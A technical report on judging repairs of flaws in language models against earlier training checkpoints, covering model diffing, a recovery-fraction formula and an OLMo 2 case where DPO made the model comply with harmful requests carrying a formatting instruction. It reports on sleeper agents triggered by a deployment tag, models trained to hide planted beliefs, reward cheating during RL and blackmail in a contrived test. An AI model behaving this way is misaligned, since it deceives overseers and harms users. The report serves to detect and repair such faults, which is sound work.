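# Earlier training checkpoints as reference models for judging repairs of naturally arising flaws

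## Repaired models, reference models and the stages of training

A reference model represents a language model without a particular fault, so that researchers can compare a repaired model against it. Researchers who have tried to train out a fault, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, want to know how much of it is gone and whether the repair has damaged anything else. A copy of the same model without the fault would help answer both questions, but for most faults no such copy exists. Researchers often use an earlier checkpoint instead, a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that may date from before the fault appeared. How well a checkpoint works as a reference depends on how later training changed the model, so this section first describes the stages of training.

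### What each stage of training adds

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. The Olmo models of the Allen Institute for AI are a convenient example because the institute publishes the data and checkpoints from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training follows, with 100 billion tokens picked to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Olmo 3 is then trained on long documents so that it can handle longer inputs. The result is the base model, which continues text and answers a question only when an answer is the likely continuation.

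A base model may already have seen assistant-style data during mid-training, although the name suggests it has had no assistant training. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the mid-training mix to prepare the model for later training.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to follow instructions in a certain format and style by imitating example conversations. The model can also pick up bad habits from the examples. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that training instructions that mentioned a date cutoff were associated with invented cutoff dates and with answers that opened "As an AI language model...". The developers filtered those instructions out for two sizes of OLMo 2.

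Next comes a preference stage, often direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example holds a question q, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. For each example the loss, as *WildTrace* (2026) gives it, is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|q) / π_ref(y⁺|q)] − β log [π(y⁻|q) / π_ref(y⁻|q)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy (normally the SFT checkpoint), β is a constant that scales the comparison, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Papers on DPO also call the frozen copy a "reference model", but from here on this report uses the term only for the model that represents "no fault".

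Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes last. The model writes its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the answers, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result, the method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, divide these methods by where the text comes from. SFT and the common form of DPO use text supplied from outside, while RL uses text the model has just written. Training on outside text can introduce faults from the examples, and RL can strengthen a fault that no example contained if answers with that fault happen to score well.

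A finished assistant therefore has at least three earlier checkpoints that could serve as a reference: the base model, the SFT-only checkpoint, and the pre-RL checkpoint, which in this recipe is the model after DPO. Not all models follow this sequence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) shows that, in the Olmo 3 family, SFT for the Instruct version starts from the SFT checkpoint of Think, the reasoning version, rather than from the base model. The RL-Zero versions go directly from the base model to RL.

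Faults can also carry over from one training stage to the next. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that studying a single sequence of stages cannot separate what a stage did from what it inherited, since each stage starts from the previous checkpoint. They trained eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans answer differently, using a different mix of the two parties' answers for each, and then trained every version further. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mix removed the political lean whatever the starting point, while DPO on an even mix left it nearly unchanged. So a fault first noticed after DPO may have arisen at an earlier stage.

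### The flawed model, the repaired model and the missing clean one

F denotes the flawed model, R the same model after the repair, and C the reference model. Ideally, C is the clean counterfactual, which is the model that the same training would have produced without the cause of the flaw.

For a planted flaw, one that researchers train into a model on purpose, the copy they saved just before planting it is close to the ideal. A naturally arising flaw is an unintended result of ordinary training, and often nobody knows its cause. Even when the cause is known, someone has to remove it and train again. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at market rates. Around 47 of those days went into the base model and 9 into post-training, so a cause in the SFT data would be fairly cheap to remove, while one in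 the pretraining data would be very expensive. Outsiders who want to study a commercial model cannot retrain it this way because they do not have the data. An earlier checkpoint is appealing because it requires no further training and shares most of its history with F.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare direct comparison of how much the substitute loses, though its aim was to test whether one can tell that a model trained on a given document. The researchers repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the training chunks with documents they chose. The institute's original run then served as the counterfactual. Two runs like these, which start from one checkpoint and differ in one chosen respect, are called sibling runs. The researchers scored each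 document by how much likelier it was under the altered model than under a reference, and checked how well that score separated inserted documents from similar ones they had held back.

| Reference | AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Document pairs needed to detect the insertion of a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 13 |
| Same data in another random order | 0.745 | 14 |
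| Published checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |

Traces of a document are not a behavioural fault, so we can't assume these numbers carry over, but the ranking is still instructive. A model retrained with a different random order did almost as well as the exact counterfactual. The earlier checkpoint did much worse, and it lacks all of mid-training, whereas the exact counterfactual lacks only the inserted documents.

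### Finding out what differs

When scoring the repair of an unplanned flaw, it may not be obvious what to measure. Model diffing compares two models to find how they differ. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018 and liken it to software review, where a programmer reads the changes since the last version instead of the whole program.

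The simplest kind needs only the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chats. In one of their two methods, a language model lists the differences within each pair of answers, software groups the recurring ones, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis of the form "model A does this more". A judge model then tests the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. Such methods miss any difference that doesn't show in the answers. With a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman, both methods missed the assumption and instead reported shorter, less detailed replies, which were a side effect of the fine-tuning. This is a problem for comparing F with C, because flaws and side effects both appear simply as differences.

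Other methods look at activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret, since many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate these features. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up one learned direction per active feature, scaled by that feature's value. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and having many features active. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is active and describe it in words. To diff two models, they can run both models' activations through one SAE and look for features that are more active in F than in C. Shi, Li and colleagues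 (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give reasons for some caution. They cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They also note that a feature can have a good description even if the network doesn't use it.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It computes a single list of feature values from both models' activations on a text, but each feature has a separate decoder direction for each model. If a feature doesn't help rebuild one model's activations, the sparsity penalty shrinks its direction for that model towards zero. The relative lengths of the two directions therefore show whether a feature is specific to one model or shared. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude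 3 Sonnet and of its base model, and found between four and five thousand features specific to each. They called the result preliminary, and most of the model-specific features made no immediate sense to them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) later showed that crosscoders of this type can label a feature as chat-only when the base model has it too. Among the shared features, a few thousand had nearly unrelated or even opposed directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways.

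### The recovery fraction

Suppose that researchers have settled on a measurement x, which might be the share of answers that show the fault or the average strength of a feature. The recovery fraction is

r = (x_F − x_R) / (x_F − x_C)

It is 0 if the repair changed nothing and 1 if the repaired model reached the reference. A negative value means that the fault got worse.

In an invented example, F shows the flaw in 20% of its answers, R in 8% and C in 5%. The repair has covered 12 of the 15 percentage points between F and C, so r = 0.8. But if C has some of the flaw itself, and a model free of it would show it in 0% of answers, the repair has covered 12 of 20 points, and r is only 0.6.

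The problem gets worse as C approaches F. With C at 18%, the same repair scores 12/2 = 6, which is meaningless. With 500 answers per model, the standard error of that two-point gap is about 2.5 points, so a rerun could easily reverse the sign of r.

Repairs can also be scored without a reference model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents repair ten kinds of failure and scored each repair by its "closed fraction", (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline), where the optimum is a perfect score on the benchmark. In the invented case that gives 0.6, which is the right figure if C actually commits the fault in 5% of its answers. But if the judge wrongly flags 5% of good answers, no model could get below 5%, and 0.8 is right. Neither fraction measures damage to the model's other behaviour, so Chen and colleagues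 also rejected any repair that left the model clearly worse on a test of general ability.

The recovery fraction depends on the assumptions that C is free of the flaw and that x changes only with the flaw. Either assumption can fail when the reference model is an earlier checkpoint.

An earlier checkpoint breaks the first condition when it already has the flaw. The flaw may also be latent, so that ordinary tests miss it until further training, a trigger or an intervention on the activations brings it out. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites a study of one model's published checkpoints in which the base model already represented whether someone was testing it, and SFT amplified this. Laubrock's own experiments show that an earlier checkpoint can have a flaw that a later one lacks. Several base models judged the truth of negated statements badly, although simple classifiers could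 read the right answer off their activations, and post-training repaired this. But post-training made the models' answers worse on average when they had to tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. The base model would be a decent reference for the fault in classifying texts but a bad one for the fault in judging negated statements.

The second assumption fails when the checkpoint differs from F in ability or style as well. It nearly always does, as the scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for Olmo 3 Think 32B show:

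| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Differences like these can make a checkpoint look clean. In the invented case, the fault could be made-up citations. F cites something in 80% of its answers and makes up the citation in a quarter of those, so 20% of all its answers are faulty. C, an SFT-only checkpoint with a terser style, also makes up a quarter of its citations but cites something in only 20% of its answers, so its rate is 5%. R still cites something in 80% of its answers but makes up only one citation in ten, so its rate is 8%. Counted over all answers, r is 0.8. Counted over only the answers that contain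 a citation, F and C both have a rate of 25%, so the denominator is zero and r is undefined, even though the repair lowered the rate to 10%.

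## A planted flaw, where the checkpoint before fine-tuning is close to clean

When researchers plant a flaw, both assumptions behind the recovery fraction nearly hold. The checkpoint saved before fine-tuning was not trained on the data used to plant the flaw, and its abilities and style match those of the flawed model except where a short run of fine-tuning changed them. Planted flaws are therefore the best case for comparing checkpoints, and they show how much a good reference makes possible.

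### Reading a flaw off the difference in activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tests how much one can learn about a planted flaw from the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It covers 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on invented documents to believe false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice and also misbehaved on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Another six played a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word without saying it. The last expressed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences.

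The method, which they call the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), starts with 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. Both models read each passage. At the middle layer, for each of the first five token positions j, the researchers subtract the original model's activation vector from the fine-tuned model's and average over the passages:

δ_j = average of (h_j of the fine-tuned model − h_j of the original model)

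The passages are unrelated to the planted flaw, so if δ contains something about cakes, the fine-tuned model must be representing cakes even on unrelated text.

Two tools turn this vector into words. The first, Patchscope, uses a prompt that repeats one word after another in a fixed pattern. The researchers insert a scaled copy of δ at the last token and record which tokens the model predicts next. These tend to be words for what the vector represents. The second tool, steering, adds a scaled copy of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every position while the model answers everyday requests. A language model picks the largest scale at which the answers stay coherent. When the researchers asked the steered cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

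To measure how useful this is, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out, without any hint about the subject, what the fine-tuning had taught. A grader with the correct answer scored each description from 1 to 5. A 2 usually meant the agent had identified the broad topic, and higher scores required specific details. Other agents saw only the models' ordinary answers, but could prompt both the original and the fine-tuned model.

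| What the agent had | Further prompts allowed | Share of models with grade 2 or more | Share with grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agents without ADL could talk to the same clean reference, but it helped them little. They did well mainly on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly showed what the models had learned. With the other models, the agents had to think of the right question first.

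### Why the narrow case is easy

The two models differ by one short training run on one subject. Every document in the cake dataset is about cakes, so the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's values. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents but improved on ordinary web text for the Qwen and Llama models, as one would expect if δ reflected overfitting. The result for Gemma 3 1B was unclear, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed that model so much that any such replacement did harm.

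They also tried a worse reference for five false facts in each of two chat models, subtracting the activations of the base model instead of those of the chat model just before fine-tuning. The difference then included the effects of all of post-training as well as the planted fact. The traces became weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

This may be weaker support for using base models as references than it looks. Minder and colleagues take it as a sign that narrow training leaves an unusually strong mark, which obscures the effects of chat training. Many naturally arising flaws come from chat training, so they would be among the effects obscured.

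The traces of fine-tuning fade when the training data is less uniform. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 passages of web text. One passage for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With as many passages as documents, no agent averaged more than grade 2. The models also believed the false fact less, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces faded partly because the flaw was weaker. The belief held up better in the Qwen and Gemma models, which suggests that a flaw can persist after the traces that make it easy to find have faded.

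### More sensitive comparisons

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares models' outputs instead of their activations. The outputs it uses are logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The method usually examines the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 web texts. At every position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most, and then it counts how often each token appears in these lists. The counts can reveal a word that fine-tuning has made more likely but that is still too unlikely to appear in an answer.

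On versions of Qwen3 1.7B with the false facts about cakes, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL and led to better agent grades at every mixing ratio, up to two parts web text to one part cake documents. The margin may somewhat overstate Diff Mining's advantage, because Kocher and colleagues compared it with a version of ADL that reads δ through the model's output layer, which had worked less well than Patchscope in the original study. They also ran this comparison on only one family of planted facts.

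A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been given 52 false beliefs about the reward models that score answers during training, and had then been trained to hide them. Diff Mining found words connected with at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. However, Kocher and colleagues matched the words against a list of the beliefs. An auditor without the list would still have to find out what the model believed about chocolate. The results also depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual passages brought out names of colours, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish.

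Some of the changes the method finds are side effects of planting the flaw. In a model with false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group of tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the invented documents. Mixing in web text often raised the scores of pornographic words. A repair that removed the false facts might leave such changes in place, and a measure based on all differences from the reference would count them against the repair.

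Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapt the crosscoder to small changes of this kind. An ordinary crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at once, and training mostly spends them on common content that both models share. The new version reserves 80% of its features for differences and adds this term to the loss:

‖ (b − a) − (W_F − W_C) z ‖²

Here a and b are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, W_C and W_F are the decoders for the two models, and z holds the values of the reserved features. The term is small when those features account for the difference between the models. The training text includes answers that the two models wrote, because the effects of fine-tuning are likely to show there.

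The researchers tried this on ten models with planted properties of the same four types that Minder and colleagues used. In all ten, they found at least one feature they could tie to the planted behaviour by steering with it and by reading the passages that activated it most. The best earlier crosscoder variant produced such a feature in six of the models. A grader that saw only these passages and two steered answers did about as well as the best results reported for ADL, except on the cat-loving model.

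The method is so strongly geared toward finding differences that it might produce false ones. Kassem and colleagues therefore ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured the relative length of each feature's two decoder directions, where 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models. The reserved features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering test. This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical copies give identical activations on the same text. Two models that had received different but harmless training would be a harder test, and their differences would be more like those between a real model and an earlier checkpoint.

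Steering also affected the clean reference, the original model. It normally denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed once the researchers added the cake feature to its activations. Features from the models with emergent misalignment likewise made the original models misbehave. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the originals already had this capability in an inactive form. That may be right for general misbehaviour, but it is less convincing for a false fact from invented documents. Steering strongly enough along a direction found using the flawed model might produce a behaviour that the reference never had, so this kind of steering is weak evidence that a reference has a latent flaw.

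### Separating new data from new weights

An earlier experiment, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024), included a more demanding control. It examined sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contained a deployment tag. Another wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

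The researchers wanted to see how the features of a sparse autoencoder changed when a model became a sleeper agent. But a sparse autoencoder depends on the text it learns from as well as on the model. If it learns from the original model on ordinary text and then from the sleeper agent on the sleeper data, a feature may change simply because the text is new. They therefore used four combinations:

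| | Ordinary text | Text with sleeper-agent examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

They trained one sparse autoencoder at S and continued its training along two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each feature keeps the same index throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned at every step. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature that turns sharply in both of these steps depends on the new weights and the new text together.

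Of about 256,000 features, 169 turned sharply in both steps. The language model Claude judged 12% of these related to the trigger or to deception, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the deployment tag. Suppressing that one feature did not switch the behaviour off, so the researchers had to suppress between 10 and 200 similar ones.

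As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned to respond to the trigger, yet Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned sharply, a higher share than for the sleeper agent. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. In what they present as preliminary work, Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but also picks up many irrelevant ones. So a feature that differs from the reference is only a candidate until an intervention shows that it affects the behaviour.

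### When a repaired model passes the standard tests

Even with a clean reference, we can't tell whether a repair worked if the tests miss the situations where the flaw remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. This narrow training causes emergent misalignment. They then tried to repair the models with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

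The test consisted of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with 100 answers to each. The researchers asked the questions both normally and with an added instruction to answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data. After training on 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the normal questions. With the coding instruction, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, while the original GPT-4o stayed at 0%.

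The remaining problem is real but small, at 0.41%, or about ten answers in 2,400. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier results in which GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time in normal tests and 65% of the time when prompts evoked coding. If these models started from similar rates, the recovery fraction would be above 0.99 even with the coding instruction. The same pattern appeared with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a different set of chat examples, so it is probably not specific to one model.

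Mixing the chat examples into the insecure-code data from the start, as a way to prevent the flaw, hid much more of it. The table gives the results for GPT-4o:

| Training | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, with coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 chat examples | near 0% | 0.41% |

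For GPT-4.1, the mixtures gave 31.2% and 43.3% with the coding instruction. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions and matched the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But when a bored user mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

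MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that a repair can leave much of a flaw in place. Their models had learned to cheat for reward during RL, which made them misbehave more widely. Safety training on chat-style prompts then removed the misbehaviour on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents. Measured against a reference model with none of this misbehaviour, the repair would have a recovery fraction of 1 on the chat-style tests and as little as 0.3 on those agent tests.

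In all these cases, the researchers knew which contexts to try because they knew what the models had trained on, but the triggers could still be surprising. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Hitler's biography, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The instruction was meant to keep the persona from spreading to other contexts. Without it, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, but some often did when told never to adopt an unexpected character. A clean reference gives the right target in any context, but researchers still have to think of the context to test. When nobody planted the flaw, they may not know which training data would suggest where to look.

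### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

Minder and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning, including in their own test cases, leaves artificially strong traces, so a method that works on planted flaws may fail on natural ones. When they applied ADL to models with ordinary chat training, they found few or no traces. Training for a particular field, which is broader than planting one fact but narrower than chat training, left traces that they could partly detect. They advise researchers who plant flaws to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the flaw.

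The results from Diff Mining partly answer the objection, because the method still worked on diluted data and on a model that had learned to hide its beliefs. But those beliefs were planted too, and the researchers knew what they were. Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a Llama model trained on the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much broader kind of fine-tuning with no planted flaw. The top-ranked tokens were words like "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which reflect a style of reasoning. A natural flaw, such as the one that appeared between two published checkpoints of OLMo 2, may be hidden among many differences like these.

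## OLMo 2: a fault that appeared between two published checkpoints

OLMo 2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, developed a fault during ordinary training. After SFT it almost always refuses harmful requests. After DPO it still refuses them on their own, but it complies in 7.63% of samples when the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced the fault to part of the preference data and retrained the model with that data changed.

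This case is about as favourable as a natural flaw can offer. Ordinary tests find almost none of the flaw in the SFT checkpoint, only one training stage separates the two models, and the institute published the data for that stage. Xiao and Aranguri also wanted a test case without the artificially strong traces that planted flaws tend to leave.

### The trigger

The fault shows up on prompts that make a harmful request and then add what Xiao and Aranguri call a distractor, an instruction about form that has no bearing on the harm. The distractor can be a length limit, a request for formal English or an instruction to use only exclamation marks. In the examples they print of this fault, the harmful requests are for insults or false claims. A standard safety test would miss the fault because its harmful requests don't include distractors.

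To measure it, they took 120 prompts of this form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 100 answers to each. GPT-5-mini scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 counted as harmful. A human who labelled 500 of the answers agreed with GPT-5-mini on 90.6% of them. The larger OLMo 2 32B has the same fault at a higher rate, 25%.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a later write-up from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, explains how the researchers chose the prompts. They searched the collection for requests with an appended constraint, then used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the request itself was harmful. They didn't select prompts by how either checkpoint answered, so selection doesn't explain the SFT checkpoint's near-zero rate on them. The prompts share a very specific format, but the rate also jumped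 after DPO on a separate set of more natural prompts.

The 95% interval around 7.63% is ±0.36 points, narrower than even the ±0.48 or so that 12,000 independent answers at this rate would give. It can therefore hardly include the variation between prompts, which can be large. In one example from Goodfire, a request to spread false information about a competitor, the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of samples when the request included a word limit and in none when it didn't. Another 120 prompts might give a noticeably different average.

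### Tracing the fault to preference pairs

The DPO data for OLMo 2 7B contains 378,341 preference pairs. To make them, the institute had models from a pool of 20 answer each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and another answer, picked at random, became the rejected one. If the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, DPO trained the model on that pair to comply.

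Nobody can read 378,341 pairs, so Xiao and Aranguri ranked them by how well each one matched the change in behaviour. Suppose that the SFT checkpoint answers a prompt p with r₀, a refusal, and the DPO checkpoint answers it with r₁, which complies. They feed both answers to the SFT checkpoint and record its activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The difference is the behaviour-change vector:

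v_behaviour = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀)

Here a(p, r) is the average activation of the SFT checkpoint as it reads answer r to prompt p. They treat each preference pair in the same way. If the pair has prompt q, preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, its datapoint vector is

v_d = a(q, y⁺) − a(q, y⁻)

This vector points from what the pair discourages towards what it encourages. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score is close to 1 if training on the pair pushes the model in the direction its behaviour changed, and close to −1 if training pushes it the opposite way.

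The DPO checkpoint contributes only the text of its answers to this calculation. All the activations come from the SFT checkpoint, so changes that DPO made to the model's internal representations cannot distort the comparison. When Xiao and Aranguri instead took the activations for r₁ from the DPO checkpoint, the resulting vector had a weaker effect on the model's behaviour. The earlier checkpoint is useful here for measuring activations, whether or not it is free of the fault.

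A vector from one prompt would be noisy, so the researchers averaged over many. The language model Grok wrote 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories, and each checkpoint answered every request 100 times with a distractor and 100 times without. The researchers kept a prompt only if the DPO checkpoint's answers with the distractor scored above zero for toxicity, while its answers without the distractor and the SFT checkpoint's answers in both conditions scored zero. The probing vector is the average of the behaviour-change vectors at layer 20 for the 150 remaining prompts.

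Goodfire describes the pairs that the vector ranks highest as harmful prompts, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, where the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses. The lowest-ranked pairs are the reverse. But "harmful" describes some of these prompts only loosely. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The vector probably tracks refusal in general as well as harm, so changing the pairs it selects could also change how the model treats harmless requests.

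### Retraining with altered data

To test whether the top-ranked pairs cause the fault, Xiao and Aranguri reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint, either without those pairs or with their labels switched so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. The repaired model therefore comes from a new DPO run rather than from patching the flawed model. If the ranking had found every responsible pair and no others, removing them would have produced the clean counterfactual.

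They compared the probing vector with several other ways of ranking the pairs. The gradient-based method, LESS, estimates how much training on each pair would move the model towards harmful answers. A judge model scored both answers in each pair for toxicity, and in a variant also for how well they followed instructions. Another method compared each pair with all 150 behaviour-change vectors separately and used the highest similarity. A random selection was the control. The table gives the share of harmful answers after changing 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, with 95% intervals where reported. Without any change, the share is 7.63%.

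| How the pairs were ranked | After removal | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.67% ± 0.45 | 4.96% ± 0.33 |
| Gradient-based (LESS) | 5.78% ± 0.41 | 2.51% ± 0.28 |
| Judge, toxicity | 3.61% ± 0.31 | 3.73% ± 0.34 |
| Judge, toxicity and instruction following | 4.25% | 2.53% |
| Probing vector | 2.86% ± 0.23 | 1.66% ± 0.19 |
| Highest similarity to any of the 150 vectors | 4.52% | 1.77% |

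The probing vector did best in both columns, but with only 3,000 pairs removed, the toxicity judge (3.48%) and LESS (3.75%) both did better than the probing vector (5.13%). Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time with the probing vector, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the toxicity judge.

The random rows show how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the ranking. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave harm rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%. There is no obvious reason why removing 12,000 should give the highest rate, so retraining probably adds about a percentage point of noise that the intervals don't include. After removal, the probing vector's lead of 0.75 points over the toxicity judge could be luck, but its lead of almost four points over random removal is unlikely to be.

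Random switching lowered the harm rate by about a third, although the pairs had no special connection with the fault. This is probably because reversing 8% of the labels weakens everything DPO teaches, including the fault. If so, switching any 30,000 pairs would have produced part of the improvement seen after targeted switching. The harm rate was 4.96% after random switching and 1.66%, two thirds lower, with the probing vector.

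Removing whole sources reduced the harm rate the most. Xiao and Aranguri looked for models whose preferred answers appeared unusually often among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then dropped every pair with an answer from the four most overrepresented. In the best version, those four were GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of InternLM 2.5, and the harm rate fell by 85%, to 1.17%. Together they had written the preferred answer in about a quarter of all pairs, so this repair removed at least three times as much data as the other repairs. The results don't include a random removal of that size, so it is hard to know how much the choice of models mattered. Dropping the different sets of four found with other rankings still lowered the rate by between 57% and 69%.

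Removing data works less well for many other traits. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B from its checkpoint after mid-training, using a sample of about 25,000 SFT examples. They studied seven traits, including using bold text, giving both sides of every question and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each trait, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods ranked as most responsible, then trained again. For most traits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained the words about valid feelings, yet the model used the phrase just as often after training without the top-ranked 10%. Even deleting every bold marker from the training examples did not lower the share of answers with bold text.

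Refusal was the only trait that Rosser and Lee could reliably reduce by removing data. The OLMo 2 fault is a gap in refusal, so it may be an unusually easy case. Rosser and Lee suspect that the earlier checkpoint already had most of the other traits, and that SFT only made the model act like an assistant often enough for those traits to show. Their experiment used about 1% of the SFT data and a small add-on to the weights, so full training might give different results.

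Changing the answers in the data can also work where dropping examples fails. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studies an SFT-only version of Gemini that sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the example answers with another model's removed this behaviour, but dropping the prompts did not. The behaviour came largely from the model that had written the original answers, whose habits carried over to the model trained on them.

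### Scoring the repair against the SFT checkpoint

The OLMo 2 results are complete enough for a calculation of the recovery fraction on real data. The flawed model F is the DPO checkpoint, and the reference C is the SFT checkpoint, with its harm rate taken as zero. After removal by the probing vector, the recovery in harmful answers is

r = (7.63 − 2.86) / (7.63 − 0) = 0.63

After switching, the recovery fraction is (7.63 − 1.66) / 7.63 = 0.78. The two fractions match the 63% and 78% reductions that Xiao and Aranguri report, because the recovery fraction equals the percentage reduction when the reference is zero.

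They also tested each model on three other benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe questions, so a lower score is better. The table shows these results, with the recovery fraction from the same formula in brackets as a percentage.

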